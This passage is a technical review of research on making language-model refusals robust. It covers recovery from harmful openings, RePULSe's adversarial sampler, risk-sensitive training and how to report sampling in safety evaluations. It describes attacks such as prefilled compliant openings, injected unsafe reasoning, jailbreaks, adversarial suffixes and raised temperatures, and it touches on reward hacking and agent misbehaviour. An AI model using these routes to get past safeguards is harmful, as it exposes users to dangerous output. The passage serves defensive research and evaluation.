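Each attempt changed the request, so this test measures how well refusals hold up across thousands of versions of a prompt, not across repeated tries of the same prompt with different decoding settings. Recovery training left a failure rate of 1% to 11% when Qi and colleagues varied the decoding on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but 58% when Coalson and Hong altered the requests for a Llama 2 model of the same size. Coalson and Hong also made far more attempts and used a different judge and different requests, so the gap can't be attributed to the altered wording alone.

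As in other tests with thousands of attempts, the judge's false alarms could account for many of the remaining failures. They can't explain the fall from 98%, though, because they would have affected the original model too.

Over the six ordinary jailbreaks, fail-closed alignment had the lowest average, though its lead over LAT was not quite statistically significant. It had a clearer advantage in avoiding needless refusals, answering 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while none of the other trained models averaged much above 60%. Its training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably helped. Training on harmless borderline prompts might also have reduced the needless refusals that came with recovery examples.

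The same trade-off appeared in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, a 2026 model. DeepRefusal cut average jailbreak success from 46.0% to 0.7%, and fail-closed alignment cut it to 1.9%. But the model answered only 38% of the harmless XSTest prompts after DeepRefusal, compared with 100% after fail-closed alignment.

A model can resist disguised requests well and still fail to recover from a bad opening. When Coalson and Hong gave five models the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, fail-closed alignment lowered the average failure rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. With it, three of the models failed on at most 5.5% of requests, but Llama3-8B, which resisted jailbreaks best, failed on 83.5% to 87.5%. The team concludes that some models may still need explicit training on bad openings.

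Lost safety is also hard to restore fully. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* describes an attempt to repair models whose safety had weakened after training for other tasks. Attacks that supplied a harmful opening still succeeded 44.5% of the time after the repair, though the paper reports this as substantially better than existing methods.

### Recovering in the middle of a thought

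Coalson and Hong didn't test reasoning models, which can go wrong long before they start the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how one model's reasoning affects the safety of another's answers. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models of different sizes that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They took the first 200 words of the least safe model's reasoning and had the other four models continue from there. The average share of safe answers from those four fell from 58% to 37%, and even the largest and safest model fell from 72% to 35%. When the other four models continued the safest model's reasoning instead, their average rose from 44% to 64%.

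Their training method, RECAP, inserts bad reasoning into reinforcement learning. For some harmful requests, the model has to continue from reasoning written by a less safe model, and for some harmless requests, from reasoning written by an overcautious model that was heading toward a refusal. The reward depends on the final answer, so a model that continues in the same direction gets a low reward in both cases. RECAP trains the model only on the tokens that come after the supplied reasoning.

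Supplied openings also address the shortage of failures in ordinary reinforcement learning. RECAP's training algorithm discards groups of samples in which every answer is good or every answer is bad. If the model recovers from a supplied opening half the time, about 94% of groups of five will contain both good and bad answers and produce an update.

Peng and colleagues trained two of the models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of them mathematics problems. They report that, compared with the same reinforcement learning without supplied reasoning, safety improved by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks. Helpfulness on harmless requests that look dangerous rose by 7.8%, and performance in mathematics did not decline. The jailbreak tests supplied no reasoning, so the models had also learned to recover from bad reasoning they produced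 themselves.

RECAP's gain in helpfulness contrasts with the needless refusals that Coalson and Hong measured after recovery training. The overcautious openings plausibly explain the difference, because training on them teaches a model to abandon a mistaken refusal as well as a mistaken answer. However, RECAP also used different models and a different training algorithm, which may account for part of the difference. The frequency and length of the openings in training affected the balance between safety and needless refusals.

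Peng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. One replaced the model's entire reasoning, and another reset the reasoning to a bad opening each time the model recovered. They report that the trained models stayed safe under both. This is a harder test than any in the 2024 study, although the team that built the defence also designed the attacks.

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that openings from another model cover only a small part of what can go wrong. A model's own mistakes differ from those of the model that supplied the openings, and they change during training. Coalson and Hong's work gives this objection some indirect support. On Gemma2-2B, their method had a 46.8% lower attack success rate when the training answers came from the model itself than when they came from elsewhere. The support is indirect because those answers were refusals and ordinary helpful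 replies, not mistakes.

*Self-ReSET* collects bad beginnings from the model during training. While the model reasons, a separate guard model labels each token safe or unsafe. When two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores everything up to that point. Later, the model starts from the stored reasoning and gets a reward if it reaches a safe answer. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries first, so it holds the model's recent mistakes.

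Zhang and colleagues trained three reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. Refusing a harmless request earned no reward. They report that the models became better at resisting jailbreaks, especially unfamiliar ones, without refusing needlessly more often or getting worse at mathematics. They also report that the models recovered from unsafe reasoning more often than models trained with rival methods, including RECAP.

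This method is closer to training on sampled failures than anything Qi and colleagues did, because the bad beginnings come from the model's own outputs. But it can only store mistakes that the model makes. If a model starts to reason unsafely once in 1,000 attempts, one attempt at each of the 1,500 harmful requests would produce one or two bad beginnings. The three models in the study made plenty of mistakes to collect, but the method would soon run short of them on a model with stronger safety training.

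## Reinforcement learning that looks for bad outputs

Recovery training needs bad beginnings, which a model with strong safety training rarely produces. RePULSe, a method that Zhao and colleagues presented in 2025 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, trains a second model to produce them. It then lowers the probability of the whole bad output in the main model, rather than teaching that model how to continue after a bad beginning.

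### Which outputs to push down

Training could waste a lot of effort on terrible outputs that the model would never produce. Zhao and colleagues therefore define a target distribution that takes account of both how bad an output is and how likely the model is to give it. For a request x and an output y, it is

σ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × e^(−λ r(x, y))

where p is the main model's current probability, r is the reward model's score, and λ (β in the paper) sets how strongly the target favors low scores. The sign ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to one. The paper calls this parameter a temperature, but it has nothing to do with the temperature used in decoding.

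Here is an invented request with four possible outputs.

| Output | Reward | Main model | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 | 98.9% | 18% | about 0% |
| Harmful answer A | −3 | 1% | 74% | 30% |
| Harmful answer B | −3 | 0.1% | 7% | 3% |
| Worse answer C | −4 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 67% |

At λ = 10, one point of reward offsets a 22,000-fold difference in probability, so answer C dominates the target even though the model gives it only once in a million attempts. Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with λ between 5 and 30, and used smaller values with a reward model whose scores were more spread out. In practice, the target leans heavily toward the worst outputs, and the model's probabilities matter mainly when rewards are close.

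The target changes during training because p is the current model's probability. As training makes answer A rare, A's share of the target shrinks and the shares of other bad answers grow. In limited tests, a target based on the starting model and a target that kept only the outputs below a fixed reward both worked less well. The second may have done worse because it provides no signal when no sampled output is below the cutoff.

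### Training the second model

Sampling exactly from the target is infeasible because it would require a score for every possible output, so a second language model, q, is trained to approximate the target. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the target to q, which is large when q gives little probability to outputs that are likely under the target. This pushes q to cover many kinds of bad output. If training minimized the divergence in the other direction, q could reach a low divergence by producing just one kind, and the main model would get little training in avoiding the others.

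The match is never exact, so the method corrects it with importance weights. Each output yᵢ from the second model gets the weight

wᵢ = p(yᵢ | x) × e^(−λ r(x, yᵢ)) / q(yᵢ | x)

divided by the sum of the weights for that request. Angell and colleagues used such weights to estimate a failure rate, whereas here they decide how hard training pushes down each output.

For each request, a training step goes as follows.

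1. The second model writes several outputs.
2. The reward model scores them, and the software computes their weights.
3. The second model is updated to match the target more closely.
4. The main model writes its own outputs, which the reward model also scores.
5. The main model is updated using both sets of outputs.

In the last step, the main model's parameters move in the direction

E_p[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log p(y | x)] − α E_σ[∇log p(y | x)]

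averaged over requests. E_p is an average over the main model's own outputs, and E_σ is an average over the target, estimated from the second model's weighted outputs. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the main model's parameters, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α sets the strength of the added part. With α = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. The best values of α were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values made the average response too much worse, and lower ones left more bad outputs.

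The added part lowers the probability of every sampled output, and the reward affects this only through the weights. The team had first tried comparing each bad output with the average bad output. If three outputs score −6, −5 and −4, that rule makes the −4 output more likely because its score is above the average. The model quickly learned to give bad outputs that weren't the worst.

With a simpler training method, the second model could get stuck on one output. When all its outputs for a request were the same, training made that output even more likely. The rule the team chose makes no update in that case.

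### Two tokens after "This man is a"

The first experiment was small enough that the team could calculate the probability of a bad output exactly instead of estimating it from samples. DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, but an output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words, so no judge was needed. The team added up the probability that the first token was a listed one and, for each of the roughly 50,000 other first tokens, the probability of that token followed by a listed one.

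Two standard methods, PPO and the simpler REINFORCE, cut the probability of a bad output quickly at the start but only slightly after that. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended much lower. The average reward was nearly the same for all methods. The two-response model predicts this pattern when training depends on failures that the language model rarely samples.

The models could earn equal reward without remaining useful. Near the end of training, typical completions from the RePULSe model were "member member" and "contributor contributor", which are non-toxic according to a toxicity classifier but aren't coherent English. (The second model had learned to put a vulgar word after "member" instead.) This training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a very strong penalty, completions included "world leader" and "college professor". In that setting, RePULSe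 still produced fewer bad outputs than REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low rewards, and the two had similar average returns (reward minus the drift penalty).

### Longer answers on an equal budget

For more realistic tests, Zhao and colleagues trained two small chat models on 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary and adversarial ones.

| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 million | about 1 billion |
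| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Counted as bad | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
| Strength of drift penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Test outputs per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The test prompts were new but came from the same sources as the training prompts. The team trained each method with various settings and plotted the average return against the share of bad outputs. RePULSe achieved better trade-offs between the two than the other methods with Llama, and with SmolLM at the lower rates of bad outputs.

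Because of the drift penalty, reducing bad outputs below a certain level always lowers return. RePULSe can't remove this tradeoff, but in these tests it lost less return for a given reduction in bad outputs.

Running a second model takes extra computing time because each step needs outputs from both models. For a fair comparison, the team gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model half as often. RePULSe's lead was larger when all methods got the same number of updates.

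Halving the number of updates does little harm if the main model has nearly finished learning, as it had here. The other methods improved only modestly when training went from two passes through the data to four. But with weaker drift penalties, which leave more to learn, two passes of RePULSe could still beat two passes of the other methods but did much worse than four passes of those methods. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to do better than the other methods in that setting too if training runs long enough, but they didn't have the computing power to check. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to finish ordinary training first.

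The test was also limited to moderately rare failures. In another comparison, the team averaged the rewards of the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's outputs and the worst 0.3% of Llama's, choosing these fractions so that the rewards would be similar to those of the outputs counted as bad. Bad outputs therefore probably made up around one in 10,000 of SmolLM's outputs and three in 1,000 of Llama's. The paper opens with the danger of one-in-a-million failures, but only the two-token experiment could have measured failures that rare.

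### The model as its own sampler

One comparison method kept the target and the added loss but drew the bad outputs from the main model itself, to test whether the second model is needed or whether penalizing bad outputs more heavily would be enough. RePULSe did better than this version too, at least at the lower rates of bad outputs.

In theory, the two should be equivalent with enough samples. If the main model is its own sampler, the added loss amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward,

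r(x, y) − (α / Z(x)) × e^(−λ r(x, y))

where Z(x) is the number that makes the target add up to one for that request. The second model changes how many bad outputs training sees, but not which direction the update would take if the averages were exact.

The two-response model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the model draws K outputs for a request, each with probability p of being harmful, and λ is large. If the group contains a harmful answer, it gets nearly all the weight. If it contains none, the refusals share the weight, because the weights must add up to one, and the added loss pushes the refusals down. That wrong push is weak, since a response that already has nearly all the probability hardly moves. Averaged over both cases, the added loss has a fraction

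1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

of the effect it would have if the harmful answer were always supplied.

| Chance of a harmful answer | K = 5 | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.5% |

In the SmolLM test, each request got five outputs, which would seldom have included one of the model's rare failures. The two-token experiment used a batch of 500 for one prompt, which should have kept the loss effective for longer, but not indefinitely. Once failures are rare enough, the loss's effect shrinks in proportion to p, and failures again decline slowly, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

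This ablation is the most direct evidence that seeking unlikely bad outputs helps beyond what a harsher penalty does. Neither comparison fully matched the training budgets. With equal samples, the version without a second model made twice as many updates, and with equal updates, RePULSe drew about twice as many samples. RePULSe did better in both comparisons, so the difference in budget can't easily explain the result. But the second model added settings to tune, and the team could do only a limited search for any of the methods.

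### Ten prompts under attack

Zhao and colleagues also used an automated attack that adds optimized text to a request. They chose ten prompts by hand, ran the attack against each trained model, and sampled 1,000 outputs per attacked prompt. An attack counted as successful if any output had a reward below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, and with Llama the benefit came at higher values of α.

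The test is sensitive to rare failures because it repeats each prompt so often. An attacked prompt that gives a bad output once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of counting as a success for the attacker. If the rate is once in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10%. The lower success rate may therefore reflect fewer bad outputs per attempt rather than special resistance to the attack.

Ten prompts is a very small sample, and each one accounts for ten percentage points of the result. The prompts ranged from requests about violent crimes to insults for a vegetarian. Repeating the training with new random seeds shows how much the result varies between trained models, but not how much it would vary with other prompts.

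### A low reward is not the same as harm

The larger tests used the same reward model to train the main model and to classify outputs as bad. If the main model had learned to produce text that the reward model overrates, the measured share of bad outputs would fall without the model becoming safer. The two-token experiment is less prone to this problem because its word list was separate from the classifier.

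Zhao and colleagues deliberately set the thresholds low. After reading samples, they judged that most outputs below them were egregiously bad, while irrelevant or nonsensical text usually scored a little higher. They accept that low thresholds miss some undesirable outputs. But the training has no threshold, and with ordinary requests the second model tended toward nonsense. For example, the Llama version rambled about heavy metals when asked about the health benefits of drinking water. So some of the added training went into making bad explanations rarer, which is useful but has little to do with refusal.

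Short outputs are another problem. After training, SmolLM typically responded to a harmful request by praising the question and saying that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Its outputs stop at 20 tokens, usually before a refusal or an answer has begun. Llama's 100 tokens were enough for clear refusals. Neither test could detect an answer that turns harmful after the cutoff. If safety training tends to be shallow, a method that trains only on the first 20 tokens seems unlikely to correct that.

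### Temperatures and stronger models

The team didn't test the trained models at different temperatures, so it is unknown whether their refusals hold up better when someone changes the decoding settings. In a simplified case with just one refusing and one complying token, training that lowered the failure rate a hundredfold at T = 1, from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, would still lower it at T = 2, but only tenfold, from 3.1% to 0.3%.

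No one seems to have published a replication of RePULSe or a test of it on a larger model, either. Each Llama training run took about 16 hours of processor time in total, far less than commercial models use in training.

Training against a model with stronger safety training might also leave the second model with too few bad outputs to learn from. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier sampling method by some of the RePULSe researchers, for events that are either present or absent. RePULSe bases its second model's training on that method, but its graded reward makes the problem somewhat less severe. An output that scores −2 can guide the second model toward one that scores −5 before it has ever produced a −5. This advantage would disappear for failures with no near misses, such as a single dangerous command in an otherwise normal answer.

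Someone could steal the deliberately harmful second model. Zhao and colleagues reply that the method creates no new capability, because anyone could get a similar model by running ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed. This is true of people who can already train models, but it is less reassuring about people who can't train one and could only steal it.

### Optimizing the worst responses

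Risk-sensitive training also focuses on bad outputs, usually without a second model. Its most common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over a chosen share of the worst outputs, such as the worst 5%. If a model scores 1 on 99% of its outputs and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.99. Its CVaR is 0.8 for the worst 5% and 0 for the worst 1%.

Chaudhary and colleagues applied this to language models in 2024 by ranking sampled outputs and training on the lowest-scoring ones. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues trained one model on a range of values of c, so that an operator can choose the degree of caution after training. A creative-writing service might use a larger c than a medical one. They report that, in tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as models trained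 separately for each value.

Both methods sample outputs from the model they are training, so failures are still scarce in the training data. In the two-response model, with rewards of 1 and 0, the CVaR is 1 − p/c once p is below c, while the ordinary average is 1 − p. Training on the worst 1% is therefore equivalent to multiplying the penalty by 100, which makes p fall faster but still as 1/t. Zhao and colleagues describe the 2024 method as close to their own baseline, which has no second model.

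*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the entire distribution of harm scores, because the average can be low even when a few outputs are terrible. Its rule, first-order stochastic dominance, requires the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. The paper reports fewer safety violations than a method that limits only the average, with competitive helpfulness. However, the constraint is checked on samples, so a harm level that no sample reaches can't affect the training.

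### Other ways to find failures

Some training methods find rare outputs by sampling many candidates and keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* contrasts this with GRPO, a common method that compares a few outputs to the same prompt. It discusses an earlier experiment that sampled 160 candidates. If each candidate has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, a pool of that size has a 15% chance of containing a harmful one, compared with 0.5% for a group of five. If the reward is faulty, this selection can find and reinforce an unlikely harmful strategy. RePULSe has the same weakness, because its reward model determines which outputs its second model searches for.

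Two papers from October 2026 address the missing training signal without training a model to misbehave. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) observes that when all the sampled answers to a request behave alike, comparing them no longer favors the safer ones. On difficult harmful prompts, the signal can vanish because good outputs may be missing, whereas a well-trained model that always refuses lacks bad ones. The paper proposes adding a step that restores a signal toward safety and treating harmless prompts separately to limit needless refusals.

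*MiRL* (2026) trains agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. It starts training attempts partway through a task, at points where an agent had misbehaved before. The agent then repeats the misbehavior at a mostly moderate rate, so training includes both good and bad continuations. In tests on 20 new starting points for each of four kinds of misbehavior, this training made the misbehavior less frequent. Rewarding only the task's outcome didn't reduce it consistently. One of the two judges in this test wasn't used in training, a check that the larger RePULSe tests lacked.

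## How a safety evaluation should set and report sampling

Researchers tested the defences described so far with different sampling settings, numbers of attempts and judges, so nobody can rank them by their published failure rates. A safety evaluation can avoid much of this problem by matching its sampling to what users can do with the model and reporting all three choices next to the results.

### Settings that users can reach

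The settings a user can change depend mostly on who runs the model, and several companies that host their own models have fixed these settings. Claude Opus 5 and some GPT-5 models accept only the default temperature, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has different defaults and constraints for different model families, so a tester has to check each model separately.

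When a company fixes the temperature, outside testers can't test greedy or high-temperature sampling and can only sample repeatedly at the default. The company can still run both tests internally.

Sometimes a setting has no effect and the tester gets no warning. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Someone who asked for temperature 0 would get ordinary samples and might publish them as greedy results. An easy check is to send a harmless, open-ended request twenty times at temperature 0. Greedy answers should be nearly identical apart from rounding differences, so if they vary as much as answers at the default temperature, the setting isn't working.

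A report on a hosted model should also state whether reasoning was on and at which effort level (Claude Opus 5 has five), because much of the randomness in a reasoning model's refusals comes from the reasoning. According to Anthropic, a request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. A tester who sent the same request to both would be comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't.

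Customers can also have refused requests rerun automatically on another model. For example, a cybersecurity request that Opus 5 refuses can go to Opus 4.8. With that option on, the tester has to record which model wrote each response.

Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that supply the beginning of the model's answer. Tests with forced openings are still useful to its developer for diagnosing shallow alignment, but customers can't run them through the company's interface.

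None of these restrictions apply to open-weight models, which users can even retrain. Nobody can test every combination of settings, so the developer has to pick a range that covers what a determined user would probably try.

### Greedy and default results

Greedy decoding is mostly repeatable, which makes it a good control when comparing two versions of a model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, but not as the only test of a model that people normally use with sampling. Testing at the default settings shows what most users get.

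An evaluation should report results under greedy decoding and under sampling separately. A single figure for both would hide differences like the one between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which were equally safe under greedy decoding but not under sampling.

"Default temperature" doesn't fully describe the sampling settings. In the repeated-request test by Nguyen and colleagues, the software also applied a repeat penalty of 1.1, which made any token from the last 64 less likely to recur. A repeat penalty can change the wording of a refusal, and possibly whether the model refuses, so an evaluation should report it with the other settings.

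### Temperatures above the default

If callers can set the temperature, the evaluation should include values above the default, such as the 1.5 and 2.0 that Howard and colleagues used. It should also use a truncation rule that keeps the text readable at those temperatures, or the model will look safer than it is for users who choose a better rule. The results should count nonsense separately because it is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

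Each setting should get the same number of samples. If a request counts as failed when any setting produces a harmful answer, every extra setting is also an extra attempt. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to a request at every setting. One try at each of 49 settings would produce at least one harmful answer 63% of the time, and so would 49 tries at the default. Without those default tries as a control, it could look as if changing the settings had broken the refusal.

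### A high temperature as a software weakness

In September 2025, MITRE added bad sampling settings to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that make software insecure. The entry, *CWE-1434*, covers products that rely on a generative model whose settings produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs".

The entry's example is a coding assistant whose temperature someone has raised from the default of 1 to 1.5. This makes the assistant more likely to recommend a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who guesses the invented name can publish a malicious package under it, and a user who runs the assistant's code will then download it. MITRE's corrected version lowers the temperature to 0.2, but MITRE warns that some risk remains and that only testing can show which temperature is best. It also suggests checking separately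 that every package exists and comes from a trusted source.

This example is about mistakes, not refusals, though the definition is broad enough to include a setting that weakens refusals. It is less helpful for failures that occur at the default setting, because there is no unusual setting to correct. The entry is also imprecise in places, such as its claim that inference parameters affect the learning rate, which is a training setting.

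MITRE recommends detecting the weakness by varying the settings and comparing the results, but rates this method as only moderately effective because the possible outcomes vary so much. When it published the entry, MITRE knew of no clear examples in CVE, the main public list of known vulnerabilities. It suggests the weakness may be under-reported, since people who report a vulnerability may describe the damage but not the setting that led to it.

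### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a model refuses a request in all of n samples. If the chance of a harmful answer is p on each attempt, a run with no failures has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still give such a run 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n we can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 3/n. This approximation is too rough for small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

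| Samples without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A model can refuse a request 100 times in a row and still have a 3% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt. At that rate, it has a 95% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in the next 100 attempts. If a test set contained 1,000 such requests and sampled each one 100 times, about 48 of them would produce no harmful answers.

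The bound assumes that the samples are independent, that the settings and wording stay the same, and that the judge detects every harmful answer. If the judge detects only 60% of them, 100 samples with no flagged answers are compatible with a failure rate of about 5%.

Pooling samples from different requests bounds only the average failure rate. A hundred requests with 100 clean samples each make 10,000 clean samples, so the average failure rate is probably no higher than 0.03%. But one request could still fail 3% of the time if the other 99 never fail, because the average would then be 0.03%.

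### The advice to take three samples

Published recommendations for the number of samples per request are much lower. Larsen suggests one sample with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling several temperatures. Larsen based this advice on 20 responses to each request from Llama 3.1 8B, repeatedly drawing a few of them and checking how often their most common label matched that of the full set.

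| Samples drawn | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

At any one temperature, the full set had only five responses, so drawing all five gives 100% agreement by definition. Larsen's statement that temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 need all five for more than 97% agreement therefore mostly reflects the size of the set rather than how many samples are enough. The agreement figures for three samples are probably too high as well, since those three make up most of the set they are compared with.

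The bigger problem for rare failures is that the reference is the most common label. If a model refuses a request 19 times and gives a harmful answer once, the reference label is "refusal", and a test that misses the harmful answer counts as correct. With a 5% failure rate, three samples have only a 14% chance of including a harmful answer, and ten have a 40% chance. Larsen also recommends voting among several responses for high-stakes decisions. A vote would discard the minority answer, which is the one a tester of rare failures is looking for, though voting is a reasonable way to find out what a model usually does.

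Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also recommend about three samples per prompt, as a good balance between computation and coverage. They gave prompts from JailbreakBench to four small models (DistilGPT2, two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a Gemma model) and drew one to five responses per prompt. Two simple rule-based judges labelled the responses, one looking for refusals and the other for harmful or instruction-like content. A prompt counted as a failure if any of its responses did. The failure rate rose with the number of responses, and most of the increase came early.

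The evidence for that number is thin. Three responses per prompt produced only 16 successful jailbreaks from DistilGPT2 and four from Gemma, so one or two responses could change the shape of the curve. DistilGPT2 never had safety training, so its results reveal little about refusals. The output that Luo and Gowda present as a typical success starts with an instruction to make a list of steps for counterfeiting money, which reads more like the request than an answer to it.

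The curve levels off early because requests that fail often usually do so within the first few attempts. If a request fails with probability p on each attempt, the probability that its first failure comes on attempt k is p(1 − p)^(k−1). For a request that fails half the time, this is 50% on the first attempt and 3% on the fifth. For one that fails once in 2,000 attempts, it is about 0.05% on each of the first five, which is far too small to see with a few hundred prompts. A curve that flattens between one and five samples therefore shows that the test has found most of the frequent failures. Rare ones could remain, as Angell and colleagues found when they drew 10,000 samples per request from Llama-3.1-8B.

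### Failure rates for several numbers of attempts

An evaluation with 100 samples per request can report the share of requests that fail within one, ten and 100 attempts without any further sampling. If c of a request's n samples are harmful, the chance that K of them, picked at random, include at least one harmful answer is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With two harmful answers in 100 samples, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is about 19%. The average of these chances over all the requests estimates the attack success rate for K attempts.

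The formula only works up to K = n. Putting the average failure rate into 1 − (1 − p)^K for larger K can give badly wrong estimates. For example, if 10 of 100 requests fail 5% of the time and the other 90 fail once in a million attempts, the average failure rate is 0.5%.

| Attempts per request | Requests with a failure, predicted from the average | Requests with a failure, actual expectation |
|---|---|---|
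| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 67% |

Using the average gives a prediction that 39% of requests will fail within 100 attempts, but only about 10% do. By that point nearly all ten weak requests have failed, most of them several times, but each counts only once. The prediction is too high whenever K is more than one and some requests are weaker than others.

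Extending the measured curve by eye can also underestimate failures. In the right-hand column, the share hardly changes between 100 and 10,000 attempts. Someone who stopped there would probably conclude that the remaining requests were safe, but most of them fail within a million attempts. A report should therefore give results up to the number of attempts made. Any estimate beyond that should use one of the methods for estimating rare failures and state its assumptions.

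An evaluation that compares two attacks also has to allow each the same number of responses. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on Vicuna-7B. One placed the request in a story and got a single response, and it succeeded on 32% of requests. The other rephrased the request repeatedly, with up to 25 responses, and succeeded on 64%. When both were allowed five responses, the story method rose to 66% and the rephrasing method fell to 16%. The change also cut the rephrasing method from five starting points to one, which may explain part of its drop. Still, the results show that a ranking at one number of responses may not hold at another.

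They also recommend testing the unmodified requests with as many attempts as the attack gets. According to their Qwen3 judge, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on half of the unmodified requests within 100 attempts, so a jailbreak that did no better in 100 attempts may have added nothing.

### Checking the judge

Repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so a judge that works well for one response per request may be unusable for 100. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human-labelled refusals, and the judge would have to classify all of them correctly.

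Having people read only the responses that the judge flags takes much less work than having them read every response. If the judge flags 150 out of 30,000 responses, one person can read all 150, and a request needs only one confirmed harmful answer to count as a failure. This removes most false alarms but does not find the failures the judge missed. If a person reads 300 of the unflagged responses and finds nothing harmful, up to 1% of the unflagged responses, or about 300, could still be harmful, so the confirmed count is best reported as a minimum.

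The labelled examples used to check a judge should include responses that are likely to confuse it. Luo and Gowda trained a word-based detector that wrongly flagged a refusal to write a threatening message. The refusal offered a list of resources, and the detector had learned to associate phrases such as "here are" with harmful instructions. The detector also missed harmful answers that didn't sound like instructions. Only three of DistilGPT2's 16 successful outputs contained one of the four instructional phrases Luo and Gowda checked for.

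Judges should also label some responses twice. Larsen found that, across all temperatures, the Claude judge gave different labels to the two responses in 0.4% of identical pairs from Llama and 3.6% from Qwen 2.5. Greedy decoding should make a judge more consistent, but it isn't possible with a hosted model whose temperature is fixed, so the tester would have to collect several labels for each doubtful response.

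### What to publish

Companies describe their pre-release tests in documents called system cards, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Readers can easily misread a refusal rate in a system card if the sampling details aren't beside it. An entry for an open model could look like this, with invented numbers that follow the same pattern as the pooling example.

| Item | Entry |
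|---|---|
| Requests | 300 direct requests, one wording each |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, then top-p 0.95, reasoning off |
| Samples | 100 per request, no early stopping |
| Harmful responses | 0.5% |
| Requests with a failure within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 0.5%, 4%, 10% |
| Nonsensical responses | 0.2% |
| Greedy result | 1 of 300 requests failed |
| Judge | Named model and version, score threshold, a person confirmed each failed request |

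The harmful-response rate predicts failures in ordinary traffic only if the test requests resemble that traffic. All the failure rates in the entry are also uncertain because the test covers only some of the requests people might send. If 30 of 300 requests fail, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar requests that would fail runs from about 7% to 14%. Sampling more responses to the same 300 requests wouldn't narrow that interval much.

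Nguyen and colleagues would also report the list of requests, how the testers chose them, and whether the judge that scored the final answers had also guided the attack. If the same model does both, the attack can end up producing answers tailored to that model's scoring mistakes.

An open model would need one such entry for each combination of temperature and truncation rule. A hosted model with fixed settings needs only one for each reasoning level customers can choose, although the company could add a result from internal testing with greedy decoding as a control.

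### What the samples cost

Claude Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges for reasoning as output even when the customer doesn't see it. If each response takes 1,200 tokens including the reasoning, testing 300 requests costs about $9 with one sample per request, $900 with 100 and $90,000 with 10,000. Input tokens and the judge cost extra.

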